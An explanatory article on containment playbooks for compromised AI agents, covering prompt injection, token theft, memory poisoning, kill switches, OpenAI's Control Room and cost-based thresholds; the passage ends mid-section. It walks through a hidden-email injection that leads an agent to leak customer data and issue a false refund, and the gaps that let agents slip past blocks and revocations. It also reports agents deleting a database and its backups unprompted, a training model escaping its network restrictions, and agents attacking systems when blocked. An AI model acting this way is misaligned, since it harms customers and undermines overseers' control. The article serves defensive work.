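# Incident-response playbooks for compromised AI agents: containment steps fixed in advance, from alert to session termination

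## What is a compromised AI agent, and what is a response playbook?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools, such as an email service or a payment system, and act on the results. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and do routine office work. An outsider who takes control of an agent can do whatever the company allowed it to do.

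Incident response is the branch of computer security concerned with finding attacks already under way, limiting the damage, removing the cause and restoring service. A playbook is a written procedure for that work, specifying who or what takes each action and under what conditions. Playbooks for agents are new, and some of the assumptions behind the long-established playbooks for ordinary computer systems fit agents badly.

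### The agent loop

A retailer's customer-service agent might have four tools, which let it read incoming email, look up a customer's account, send a reply and issue a refund. When a message arrives, the software around the model (usually called the harness) combines the retailer's standing instructions, a description of the tools and the customer's message into one text. The model produces either an answer or a request to call a tool, for example to look up the customer's orders. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model. This repeats until the work is done.

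The model's context is the text available to it at any given turn. A session is one continuous run of the agent, with its context, credentials and open tasks. The retailer's agent works through a whole morning's queue in a single session, so something it reads at nine o'clock is still in its context when it answers a different customer at ten.

The model uses the refund system only through the harness, which presents a credential, a token that the refund system accepts as proof of permission. The retailer cannot know in advance which customers will write in, so the token covers every customer's account. It allows refunds of up to, say, $200 without approval.

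That authority is much of the reason an agent poses a different security problem from a chatbot. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments that companies and research groups sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies and others. The filers repeatedly cited the same combination of unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, persistent memory, and many steps of action at machine speed. The consultancy BCG argued that the question shifts from what a model can generate to what a system may execute.

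### Routes to compromise

An agent is compromised when its actions serve an outsider's instructions, or when its credentials or components are in an outsider's hands.

The best-known way to compromise an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its operator. The attacker can type the instructions into a conversation or plant them in a web page, document or email that the agent will fetch later. This works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, according to a Center for Internet Security report covered in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). In one demonstration, a coding assistant read a documentation page containing hidden text and sent code and cloud access keys to an outside address that its default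 settings already permitted.

Training makes models more resistant to attacks, but not enough to rely on. In filings summarised by the Technology Policy Institute, two policy institutes, FAI and CSET, cite attacks that were tailored to the defence they faced and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Several companies therefore want at least one fixed rule enforced outside the model.

An attacker who steals an agent's credential does not need to persuade the model of anything, and shutting down the agent does not stop the attacker from using the credential on another machine. Online services commonly use OAuth tokens to let one another act on a user's behalf, and anyone who holds a token has the access it grants. BeyondTrust (2026) says of recent thefts of such tokens, "Every action reads as authorized because it was." The company sells access controls, but its description is accurate. In a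 small case from October, OpenCode, which provides a hosted coding service, told some users that their access keys for outside AI providers had leaked. Users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night, according to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*.

Many agents also keep notes or a searchable store of documents between sessions. If an injected instruction ends up there, a new session that reads the store starts out compromised. Morris II, a proof-of-concept worm that Help Net Security describes, used such a store. A malicious email entered the database that an email assistant drew on, and the assistant then wrote new emails containing the same instruction and sensitive information.

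Finally, someone may have tampered with the tool or the harness itself. In July 2025, an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, shipped with a prompt containing instructions for the agent to delete files, terminate servers and remove cloud data. Amazon's cloud division issued a patch two days later. This kind of tampering reaches every customer who installs the update, even those who are careful about what their agent reads.

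### When no outsider is involved

Agents also do damage that nobody asked for. An agent at PocketOS, a software company serving automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports the chief executive's explanation that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation.

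US agencies now have a name for this sort of event. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The document defines an "SI control incident", as an account in the National Law Review sets out, as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, explicit or implicit, for bounding the task or keeping human oversight. ("SI" stands for super intelligence. An executive order tells federal agencies to use the term in place of artificial intelligence, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.)

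An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. Actions caused by a prompt injection therefore count as instructed, such as when an agent emails customer records to a stranger because a message told it to. So does the behaviour of a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor. If PocketOS's agent had been within the document's scope, its deletion might have qualified as a breach of at least an implicit policy.

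This distinction has a reasonable basis, since the computer system is the target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. Raunak and Cihon (2026) had already proposed a similar split in *AI Incident Management*, a presentation at a NIST workshop in May. They separated attacks on AI, including prompt injection, from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. The repairs also differ, because after an injection someone has to find the planted text and close the way in, whereas after an uninstructed action the operator has to examine the model's training or the limits it worked under.

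In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga objects that the definition leaves out the attacks that companies using agents have to worry about, and that the document's list of things to monitor omits accounts and access tokens. The first objection is mostly about audience. The agencies wrote chiefly for organisations that train and evaluate agents, so a retailer with a customer-service agent is at best a marginal part of the audience. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the guidance is meant in particular for organisations handling unreleased systems with reduced safeguards.

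Responders often cannot tell which kind of event they are looking at. The PocketOS deletion and the one the tampered Amazon Q prompt called for would both appear in a log as deletion commands issued with a valid credential. In a sponsored article relayed by Lebanon24, a BeyondTrust specialist says that the agent's intention is usually unknown during an incident, and that the investigator works from an identity, a set of permissions and a record of actions.

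To find out who instructed the agent, someone has to search its context for the text that triggered its behaviour. That text may have arrived days earlier through a memory store, and failing to find it does not prove that it was never there. The agent's own account of its behaviour also has to be checked against other records. Because this work can take hours and an agent can delete data in seconds, the first containment step has to depend on what the agent is doing and how much harm could follow. Investigators can determine who instructed it later.

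### The incident-response life cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), better known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, is NIST's current general guidance on incidents. It replaced a 2012 edition that described incident response as a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review that fed back into preparation. That model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

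Revision 3 divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are ongoing preparation, covering policy, knowledge of the organisation's risks, and safeguards. Detect, Respond and Recover are the incident response itself. Lessons from every function feed back as soon as they appear, rather than after a final review.

The guidance also distinguishes between events, adverse events and incidents. An event is anything observable, such as a login, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, or violates or imminently threatens to violate law or security policy. An organisation declares an incident when adverse events meet criteria it has already defined.

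Containment limits further harm before anyone has understood or removed the cause. Eradication comes afterwards and removes the cause. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting software carry out some containment automatically, such as moving an infected machine to an isolated network, and recommend that human responders keep the ability to choose and perform containment by hand. They add that choosing by hand may be easier and faster with criteria in place, such as how critical the asset is, what data is at stake, how far the attack has got, and how long the measure is supposed to last.

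They describe playbooks as steps or tasks "for people to perform". That is too narrow for an agent, because software will have to take some of the steps before a person has read the alert. An agent playbook therefore has to specify what the software may do on its own. It usually does this through graduated containment, an ordered set of responses, from an alert to ending the session, in which stronger evidence or greater possible harm brings a stronger restriction. The threshold between one response and the next is a confidence level, which is either an estimated probability that the agent is compromised or a defined grade of evidence that it is.

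Pre-commitment means fixing those conditions and responses, and who has the authority to carry them out, before the incident or exercise begins. According to SP 800-61 Revision 3, an incident-response policy usually specifies which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook*, a consultant's guide, applies this to AI systems and warns that a containment step nobody has authorised leads to a meeting instead of working as a control. NIST's draft security profile for AI also includes defining the conditions for disabling an AI system's autonomy, according to Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

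### What is different about agents

Speed is the difference that people mention most. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that some of the more than 400 participants in NIST's May workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. NIST's report on the workshop concludes that life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. This is expert opinion, and nobody at the workshop seems to have timed anything. According to BeyondTrust figures repeated by Lebanon24, coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to roughly 132,000 prompts, or about ten commands per prompt. This shows how much can happen between one human decision and the next, though it doesn't measure speed.

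Much conventional detection looks for signs of intrusion, such as malware or a login from the wrong country, so it can miss a hijacked agent that calls its usual tools from its usual server with its own valid token. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants said network, device and identity monitoring may all miss a prompt injection, and that they wanted records of the agent's reasoning as well. The critics of the October document want more attention to identity logs. Both groups seem right. Identity logs are a more trustworthy record of what the agent did than its reasoning records, because the agent doesn't write them, but they contain little about why it acted.

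Delegation complicates containment. An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent with its own session and permissions, and may pass along an injected instruction with the request. Isolating the first agent's machine may leave the second agent running. The workshop participants proposed containment that follows permissions and credentials instead of machines, and listed it among the areas that still need work.

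The evidence is also in unfamiliar places. The text in an agent's context and memory explains its behaviour, so that explanation is lost if the harness discards the context when a session ends. Running the agent again may not reproduce the behaviour, because the same input can produce different output.

Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) says existing frameworks do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It warns that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend the whole system when a smaller step would have been enough.

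SP 800-61 is still relevant. The agencies built their October practices on it, and NIST plans to update it for AI. The problems are mostly in the Respond function, where the older guidance depends on someone having time to choose a response.

### A hidden instruction reaches the retailer's agent

At 9:40 an email arrives about a late parcel. Below the visible complaint is hidden text that the harness passes to the model. It instructs the agent to look up three other customers, send their addresses and order histories to an outside mailbox, and refund $180 on the sender's order, which has in fact arrived.

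The agent first looks up the sender's account, as it would for any complaint. It then opens the account of a customer whom the visible message does not mention. This is the first odd sign, but a weak one, because two people in a household may share an order, or the agent may have matched the wrong name. Two more look-ups follow, which are harder to explain. The agent then writes an email containing all three customers' details to an address that belongs to none of them. An innocent explanation is now unlikely, but if the email has gone out, the data has already leaked. The refund comes last, and because it is under the $200 limit, it looks like any other refund in the payment system that morning.

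Nelson and colleagues note the same pattern in ordinary attacks, where the signs may be more obvious later, when the impact may also be much larger. If the retailer ends the session at the first odd look-up, it will sometimes cut off an agent that made a harmless mistake and leave the rest of the morning's queue unanswered. If it waits until it is sure the agent is compromised, records will already have left. Between those two points the agent makes two look-ups and writes one email, probably in less time than an employee needs to open the alert.

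## What does each response stop, and what does it leave running?

Between the first odd look-up and the refund, the retailer can interrupt its agent at several points. Requests to the model can go through a model gateway, a service that forwards or refuses each one. A tool gateway does the same for tool calls. The identity provider issues the agent's credentials and can withdraw them. Network rules determine which addresses the agent's machine can reach, and the operating system on the host (the machine that runs the harness) can kill the harness's process.

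In a small deployment, the harness may do all of its own checking. This fails if someone tampers with the harness, as happened with Amazon Q, or if a bug makes it skip a check.

A control at one of these points does not affect traffic that takes another route. For example, someone with a stolen token can bypass it by sending refund requests straight to the refund system.

### Alert

An alert does not stop anything. Monitoring software finds a suspicious pattern in the agent's logs and messages an employee, while the agent keeps all its tools. If the agent is healthy, its work isn't interrupted and there is nothing to undo, so the retailer can send an alert at the first odd look-up. But staff have to check the alerts, and they will stop reading them carefully if most are false.

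Detection alone can take minutes. OpenAI monitors its research agents with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. An agent making one tool call a second could make 1,800 calls in that time.

After an alert, someone still has to act. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training found a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Staff had an alert within fifteen minutes, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, as NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports, but the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't,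 staff were confused about whether it should have.

### Rate limit

A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given time. The gateway in front of a tool or service usually enforces it with a token bucket. (These tokens are only counters and have nothing to do with the tokens that serve as credentials.)

The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and starts full. Each action uses one token, and new tokens arrive at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full again. When the bucket is empty, the gateway blocks further actions. In a period of length *t*, at most *b* + *rt* actions pass, because the agent can use at most *b* tokens from the start of the period and at most *rt* that arrive during it.

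A rate limit with *b* = 5 and *r* = 3 a minute allows at most 5 + 3 × 10 = 35 actions in ten minutes. Without the limit, an agent making 60 a minute would make 600. If every action were a $200 refund, the largest possible loss would fall from $120,000 to $7,000.

The limit does much less against the email that arrived at 9:40. Suppose the bucket is full and reading mail uses no tokens. Looking up the sender's own account uses one token, looking up the three other customers uses three more, and emailing their details to the outside mailbox uses the fifth. The limit delays only the refund, by at most 20 seconds.

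Any bucket that can hold one token will let one action through. If a single action, such as emailing out the whole customer list or deleting a database, does all the harm, the limit doesn't reduce that harm. Setting *b* below one would prevent the action, but only by blocking every other action too.

A rate limit is slightly more effective if it counts something other than actions. In Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, a tutorial for the company's toolkit for governing agents, each request uses an adjustable number of tokens from a limited supply, one by default. A retailer could set that number by the dollar value of a refund or the number of records a look-up returns. One large action would then use up the supply as fast as many small ones.

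Microsoft's default limits don't seem designed to contain a hijacked agent. The toolkit sorts agents into four privilege levels. A standard agent gets 20 requests a second with a bucket of 40, and an untrusted one gets 5 a second with a bucket of 10. By the formula above, these limits allow 1,240 and 310 requests in the first minute. The example agent makes 60, so neither limit would affect it, hijacked or not. Limits this high protect services from an agent stuck in a loop, one of the cases Microsoft mentions. A retailer that wants to contain a hijacked agent needs much lower limits, probably set separately for each tool.

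A rate limit's effect also depends on which agents and sessions share a bucket. Microsoft's runtime keeps one for each agent in each session, so a second session starts with a full bucket. The toolkit's service-level limiter adds a global bucket shared by all agents, so opening another session no longer gets around the limit, but a few very busy agents can then use up the allowance that the others need.

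A rate limit slows a healthy agent. At three actions a minute, and two or three actions per customer, the retailer's agent would answer about one customer a minute while its queue grew. The retailer can lift the limit at once, and the only loss is the delay. The limit gives staff more time to look at the alert, but they still have to use that time, because the agent can keep acting. Over the two and a half hours that OpenAI's September run continued, the bucket in the example would have let through 455 actions.

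### Block one call

To block a call, the tool gateway checks it against a rule before carrying it out. The retailer might allow its agent to email only the addresses on file for customers whose accounts the agent has open. If the outside mailbox belongs to nobody on file, the gateway refuses the message and no data leaves by that route. Unlike a rate limit, a block can therefore prevent a harm that takes only one action. However, the gateway has to check every call, which adds a small delay to each.

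The agent carries on, with the hidden instruction and three customers' details still in its context. It may try another route, such as putting the details in its reply to the complaint, because the rule allows the sender's address. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes agents that were given simple, benign assignments and, when blocked, attacked the system in their way. An agent following an injected instruction could do the same. The retailer would need a rule that covers the content of messages as well as their addresses, and it should treat repeated refusals as evidence of compromise. Microsoft's example code kills an agent after its rate limiter has refused it more than ten times.

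If blocking the call was a mistake, one step of one task has failed. An employee can approve the call and have the agent repeat it.

### Revoke one tool

Revoking a tool blocks every later call to it, whatever the call contains. If the retailer revokes email, the agent can't write to the outside mailbox or hide the details in a reply, but it can still look up accounts and issue refunds. Revoking refunds instead would save $180, but the agent could still leak the details by email.

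Revoking either look-ups or email prevents the leak if the agent has not yet opened the other customers' accounts. Once their details are in its context, revoking look-ups no longer prevents it.

The tool gateway can enforce a revocation from the next call onwards. If the tool's description is only deleted from the model's prompt, the model will probably stop requesting the tool, but the harness might still carry out a request if one came. Even an enforced revocation can leave the agent with another tool that does the same thing, especially if it is a coding agent. For example, an agent that has lost its file-deletion tool can delete the same files with a general command line.

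Revoking a permission from a healthy agent stops one kind of work, which staff have to take over. Because the session and its context are intact, the retailer only has to restore the permission for the agent to continue.

### Why a withdrawn credential can keep working

Revoking access at the tool gateway does not stop an attacker who has copied the agent's token and calls the refund system directly. The retailer has to revoke the token itself to stop those calls, and this may take longer than it expects.

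Many systems use signed tokens. The identity provider writes the agent's identity, its permissions and an expiry time into the token and adds a digital signature. The refund system checks the signature with a public key it already has, so it doesn't need to contact the provider. This check is fast and works even when the provider is down, but it can't detect that a token has been revoked. If the retailer's agent receives a one-hour token at 9:30 and the retailer revokes it at 9:41, the agent can't get a new token but can keep using the old one until 10:30.

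A token with a fixed lifetime has on average half of that lifetime left at a random moment. Shortening the lifetime to five minutes limits the exposure to at most five minutes, but the agent has to fetch twelve times as many tokens as it would with one-hour tokens, and an outage at the identity provider stops every healthy agent within five minutes.

Alternatively, the refund system can check each token with the identity provider when a call arrives. Revocation then takes effect immediately unless the refund system caches the answers, as services under heavy load usually do. If it caches each answer for 60 seconds, a revoked token can keep working for up to 60 seconds. A second cache in front of the first, such as a 30-second cache in a gateway, can extend that to 90 seconds.

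In Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, responders leave the agent's credentials in place and attach a deny-all policy to its role, the identity under which it uses Amazon's services. Those services check the role's permissions when a request arrives, so credentials already in circulation become useless there without anyone having to find them. However, the policy also blocks every other agent that shares the role, and it doesn't stop the agent from using a different key with an outside payment company.

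### Quarantine

Quarantine cuts the agent off from its tools, the network and other agents, and preserves its state so investigators can examine it. This requires several controls together: the tool gateway blocks the agent's calls, the identity provider or cloud service revokes its access, network rules close its remaining connections, and the host preserves its memory.

AWS recommends software that does this in a fixed order. The software first saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, then attaches the policy that denies everything, and finally notifies the workflows that depend on the agent so they can switch to a safe fallback. For the retailer, the fallback might be to send new messages to a staff inbox.

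Saving the snapshot first protects evidence that would otherwise disappear, but the agent still has working credentials while the software writes the snapshot. If the agent is sending out customer data, a few seconds are enough for it to leak more. It seems better to hold all new calls at the tool gateway, then take the snapshot, and then withdraw access.

A healthy agent in quarantine does no work, which is a significant drawback, but it keeps its place. A pause is a lighter form of quarantine. OpenAI describes a monitor that follows a long session as a whole rather than single actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the model continue if the alarm was false.

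Resuming an agent is dangerous if the alarm was real, because the hidden instruction is still in the context and the agent may carry on from where it stopped. Microsoft's toolkit includes an automatic circuit breaker that blocks an agent when its behaviour looks abnormal enough. Resetting the breaker also clears the detector's record of the agent's recent calls, which Microsoft describes as giving the agent "a clean slate", but it leaves the agent's context unchanged. If the agent was following an injected instruction, the operator has to start a new session without that text and check that it isn't in a memory store either. AWS recommends requiring more than one person to authorise restoring a quarantined agent.

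### End the session

Ending the session stops the agent's run and invalidates the credentials issued for it. AWS warns that a common mistake is to stop the agent's process but leave its credentials valid, which lets the agent start again with the same identity and permissions. This may happen without human action, because many hosts automatically restart a crashed process.

Terminating the session is the most disruptive response if the agent is healthy, and nobody can fully undo it. The retailer can start a new session, but unless it saved the old one, the new session has no record of which customers the agent had answered or which refunds it was about to issue. Staff have to work that out from the mail and payment systems, or some customers will get two refunds and others none.

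A team can end a run by killing the harness on the host or by blocking the agent's calls to the model at the model gateway. Blocking the calls keeps the agent from choosing new actions, even if the harness doesn't respond to the kill command.

### OpenAI's Control Room

The most detailed public account of stopping an agent at the model describes a system that OpenAI announced in November 2026, two months after the run that nobody stopped for two and a half hours. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

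In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that when a researcher starts a job, the job's code obtains a unique ID from Control Room. A job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job sends its ID with each request to an inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, Control Room records the job as terminated and the engines reject its requests.

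OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because it has only a few of them, whereas researchers write their own job code and change it constantly. A bug in an experiment's code therefore doesn't prevent OpenAI from stopping that experiment. The stop order applies to every model and engine the job uses, and other jobs keep running.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, as with the revoked token. OpenAI added the cache to cope with the volume of requests and says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Until then, an agent acting once a second could take another 35 actions after the order.

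CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start with the stop order, so they exclude detection and the decision to stop. If an alert takes the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows itself, the 35 seconds are about 2% of the total, even if somebody gives the order as soon as the alert arrives. Clubic reports that in sufficiently serious cases, OpenAI lets the monitoring model stop an experiment without waiting for a person, which may be the more useful change.

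If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse every research request until it works again, which engineers call failing closed. This prevents an attacker from disabling the stop function by disabling Control Room, but it also leaves experiments idle during an outage. A retailer would probably fail closed only for its riskier tools, so that a fault in the control service wouldn't halt all its customer service.

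OpenAI also runs agents and scripts that search its infrastructure for inference engines operating without the check. At launch, Control Room covered experiments on the most advanced models, and the rest of OpenAI's research was due to follow within days. It does not cover ChatGPT or the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models. OpenAI has separate shut-off mechanisms for those. These details all come from OpenAI. Clubic found no independent confirmation of the 35-second figure, and CIOL adds that OpenAI has not given figures for how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

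### Work that continues after the model stops

After Control Room cuts off a research job's model, the job's own process may keep running, as CIOL explains. The same is true of any stop at a model gateway. If the model requested a tool call just before the cut, the harness may still carry it out.

Other work no longer needs the agent. Suppose the hijacked agent had scheduled the email for noon instead of sending it at once. The mail system will send it at noon whether or not the session still exists. Withdrawing the agent's credential may not help either, because the mail system may check permission only when it accepts a message. Someone has to cancel the message in the mail system.

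A second agent working on a task delegated by the compromised one can also keep running. Under Control Room, it would stop with the first if its requests carried the same job ID, which is a good reason to share the ID. Microsoft's kill switch acts on one agent and one session at a time, so responders need a record of which agents the compromised one started and have to stop each of them.

Once the refund instruction has reached the payment provider, nothing the retailer does to the agent affects the refund. The retailer needs a compensating action, which reverses the effect of an earlier one. If the $180 refund is still pending, the retailer may be able to cancel it. After that, it has to recover the money from the customer and may not succeed. Staff can restore deleted records if there is a backup, but PocketOS's agent had deleted the backup too. No compensating action exists for the leaked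 addresses and order histories, because the retailer can ask the recipient to delete them but can't undo the disclosure. It therefore makes sense to put the strictest advance checks on actions that send data out, and to rely more on reversal for refunds.

Software engineers have long handled jobs with several steps, often called sagas, by pairing each step with a compensating action that undoes it. Microsoft builds this into its kill switch. In one of its examples, an agent is partway through opening a proposed code change, running tests and deploying to a trial environment. The code that kills the agent gives the kill switch a list of these three steps, and the kill switch marks each as "compensated", meaning rolled back.

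The list covers only unfinished steps that the calling code knows about. In the toolkit's public preview, every listed step comes back as "compensated", so an operator can't tell from the label whether a reversal failed and has to check the code repository and the trial environment directly. Rolling back everything also undoes legitimate work. If the retailer killed a healthy agent this way, an honest customer could lose a refund that was in progress.

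The compromised agent should not make the reversals. A separate program with its own credentials can make them, and each reversal should include the original payment's unique number. Otherwise, two responders who both press the button may take the $180 back twice.

### What the vendors' stop functions do

Security and cloud companies use "kill switch" for rather different things.

| Function | Where it acts | What triggers it | What it leaves to the operator |
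|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, kill switch | Software that runs the agent | A person, or code that calls it | Steps missing from the list; delegated agents |
| Microsoft, circuit breaker | The same software | A high score for abnormal behaviour | Investigating and resetting |
| AWS, containment sequence | Permissions in Amazon's cloud; dependent workflows | An alarm above a set severity, or a responder | Credentials for outside services |
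| CrowdStrike, AI Kill Switch | Model gateway, with endpoints to follow | An authorised administrator | Deciding which agent to stop, and when |
| OpenAI, Control Room | Inference engines | An engineer or a monitoring system | The job's own process; actions already under way |

The Microsoft and AWS documents are instructions for customers, so a reader can at least follow the steps. CrowdStrike's account is mostly marketing. In its press release, CrowdStrike, a security company, claims that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. The same release says that termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", so part of the claim was still a promise at launch. (An endpoint is a computer such as an employee's laptop.)

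EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that the available feature cuts an agent's access to its models through a gateway, and that controls for endpoints, cloud environments, identities, apps and browsers were still in development. On its blog, CrowdStrike (2026) describes model access as the foundation for coordinated containment across its products. For now, the product seems to have the same limits as any stop at the model gateway, including that an agent can avoid it by reaching a model another way.

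CrowdStrike requires a person to trigger the switch. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga objects that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. Parnes works for another security vendor, but the September run at OpenAI supports the point about time, since the agent ran for hours even though a person had seen the alert.

Other vendors claim finer control. According to TechRadar, Straiker's product can suspend a single agent or remove its access to particular tools and data, and Trust3 AI's can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls below a set value. Straiker's product would suit the retailer better than an on/off switch if it works as described.

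### Steering instead of stopping

The security vendor Check Point has proposed steering an agent towards a safe alternative instead of stopping it, so that a healthy agent can finish most of its work.

Steering could take two forms. The harness could add a warning to the model's context, telling it to ignore the instructions in the email and go back to the complaint. That may work, but it relies on the judgement of a model that has just followed the wrong instructions. The tool gateway could instead replace the risky action with a harmless one, which is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how the model interprets the hidden text. When the retailer's agent tries to email the outside mailbox, the gateway saves the message as a draft for an employee to read. When the agent tries to issue the refund, the gateway creates a request for approval. The agent receives an accurate result ("saved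 as a draft") and moves on to the next customer.

If the alarm was false, an employee sends the draft and the customer waits a little longer. But someone has to read the drafts, and some actions have no harmless version, such as a look-up that either returns the customer's record or doesn't. Replacement also leaves the agent running with the injected instruction in its context, so the gateway has to catch every later attempt.

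## How is a response matched to a confidence level?

Each of these responses has some drawback if the agent isn't compromised and lets some harm through if it is. The best choice therefore depends on how likely the agent is to be compromised, and the retailer can work out in advance the probability at which it should move from one response to the next.

### Thresholds from expected cost

Let p be the probability that the agent is compromised. Response *i* costs c_i if the agent is healthy and leaves harm h_i if it is compromised, so its expected cost is

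(1 − p)c_i + p h_i.

A stronger response *j* costs more if the agent is healthy but leaves less harm if it isn't. The two expected costs are equal when (1 − p)(c_j − c_i) = p(h_i − h_j). Solving for p gives the threshold above which *j* is cheaper:

(c_j − c_i) / [(c_j − c_i) + (h_i − h_j)].

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the same rule for any choice between two actions where one mistake would do more harm than the other. It can therefore be right to act on a suspicion that is probably false. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

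The table applies the rule to the retailer's agent, with invented costs in arbitrary units.

| Response | Cost if healthy (c) | Harm if compromised (h) | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 1 | 1,000 | below 0.7% |
| Rate limit | 5 | 400 | 0.7% to 4.8% |
| Revoke the refund tool | 20 | 100 | 4.8% to 47% |
| End the session | 100 | 10 | above 47% |

Responding mostly takes staff time, from a few minutes for an alert to much longer for reconstructing a lost session. The last 10 units of harm represent harm from actions already under way.

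The rule is easier to apply in odds. Moving from the rate limit to revoking the agent's refund access costs an extra 15 if the agent is healthy and avoids 300 of harm if it is compromised. The move is worth making once the odds of compromise exceed 15 to 300, or 1 to 20.

If the agent could do ten times as much damage, every h would be ten times as large and the thresholds would fall to about 0.07%, 0.5% and 8.2%. An operator therefore can't copy one agent's thresholds to another with different tools or higher limits.

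Estimating c and h is harder than the algebra. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure the entries in such a table from different starting points. Ending a session wastes the same staff time whether or not the agent was hijacked, but the table above leaves that time out of h, which is why h is only 10 in the row for ending a session. This doesn't affect the result, because a hijacked session has to end sooner or later, whatever the first response is. Including the lost time would add the same amount to every row of the h column, and the formula uses only differences within a column.

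Some responses are never worth using. Revoking refund access still lets a hijacked agent email customer data, so h for that response might be 350 instead of 100. The threshold for adopting it then rises to 23%, while the threshold for moving from it to termination falls to 19%. It is not the cheapest option at any probability, so the retailer should go straight from the rate limit to ending the session at about 20%.

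The figures also change during an attack. *Cost Models*, part of a 2000 paper on intrusion detection, accounts for the damage already done before anyone responds. Only the harm that a response can still prevent should count in its favour. Once the customers' details have leaked, the remaining harm may be a single $180 refund, so stopping the agent is worth less than it was a minute earlier, even though the evidence is now stronger.

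*Cost Models* also suggests a way to compare damage and disruption when they have no common unit. A team first decides which minor attacks it would leave alone, chooses figures that produce that decision, and scales the other figures relative to those. This method is rough, but it makes the team's choices consistent with one another.

### Base rates

To calculate p, the retailer needs both the detector's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are compromised.

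Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is compromised, and that a detector flags 90% of compromised sessions and 1% of healthy ones. Out of 100,000 sessions, 100 are compromised, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy sessions. Only 90 of the 1,089 alerts are real, so after one alert the probability p that the session is compromised is about 8.3%.

At that probability, revoking the refund tool has an expected cost of about 27, compared with 38 for the rate limit. Ending the session would cost about 93, more than the 84 for only sending an alert. With the tenfold harms, 8.3% is just high enough to justify ending the session. The base rate of 0.1% is then above the first threshold, so the agent should work under the rate limit at all times, even before an alert.

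Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to check the alarms. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argued that people still lacked a clear idea of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be.

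The base rate is also the least certain number in the calculation, because few operators have seen enough hijacked sessions to estimate it. An estimate could quite possibly be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the retailer's true rate is 1 in 10,000, one alert from the same detector means a 0.9% probability that the session is hijacked, and the rate limit is the cheapest response. If the true rate is 1 in 100, the probability is 48%, and ending the session is cheapest.

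### False-alarm rates of real agent detectors

The hypothetical detector flags compromised sessions 90 times as often as healthy ones. An alert therefore multiplies the odds of compromise by 90, a factor called the likelihood ratio. Published detectors often have much lower ratios.

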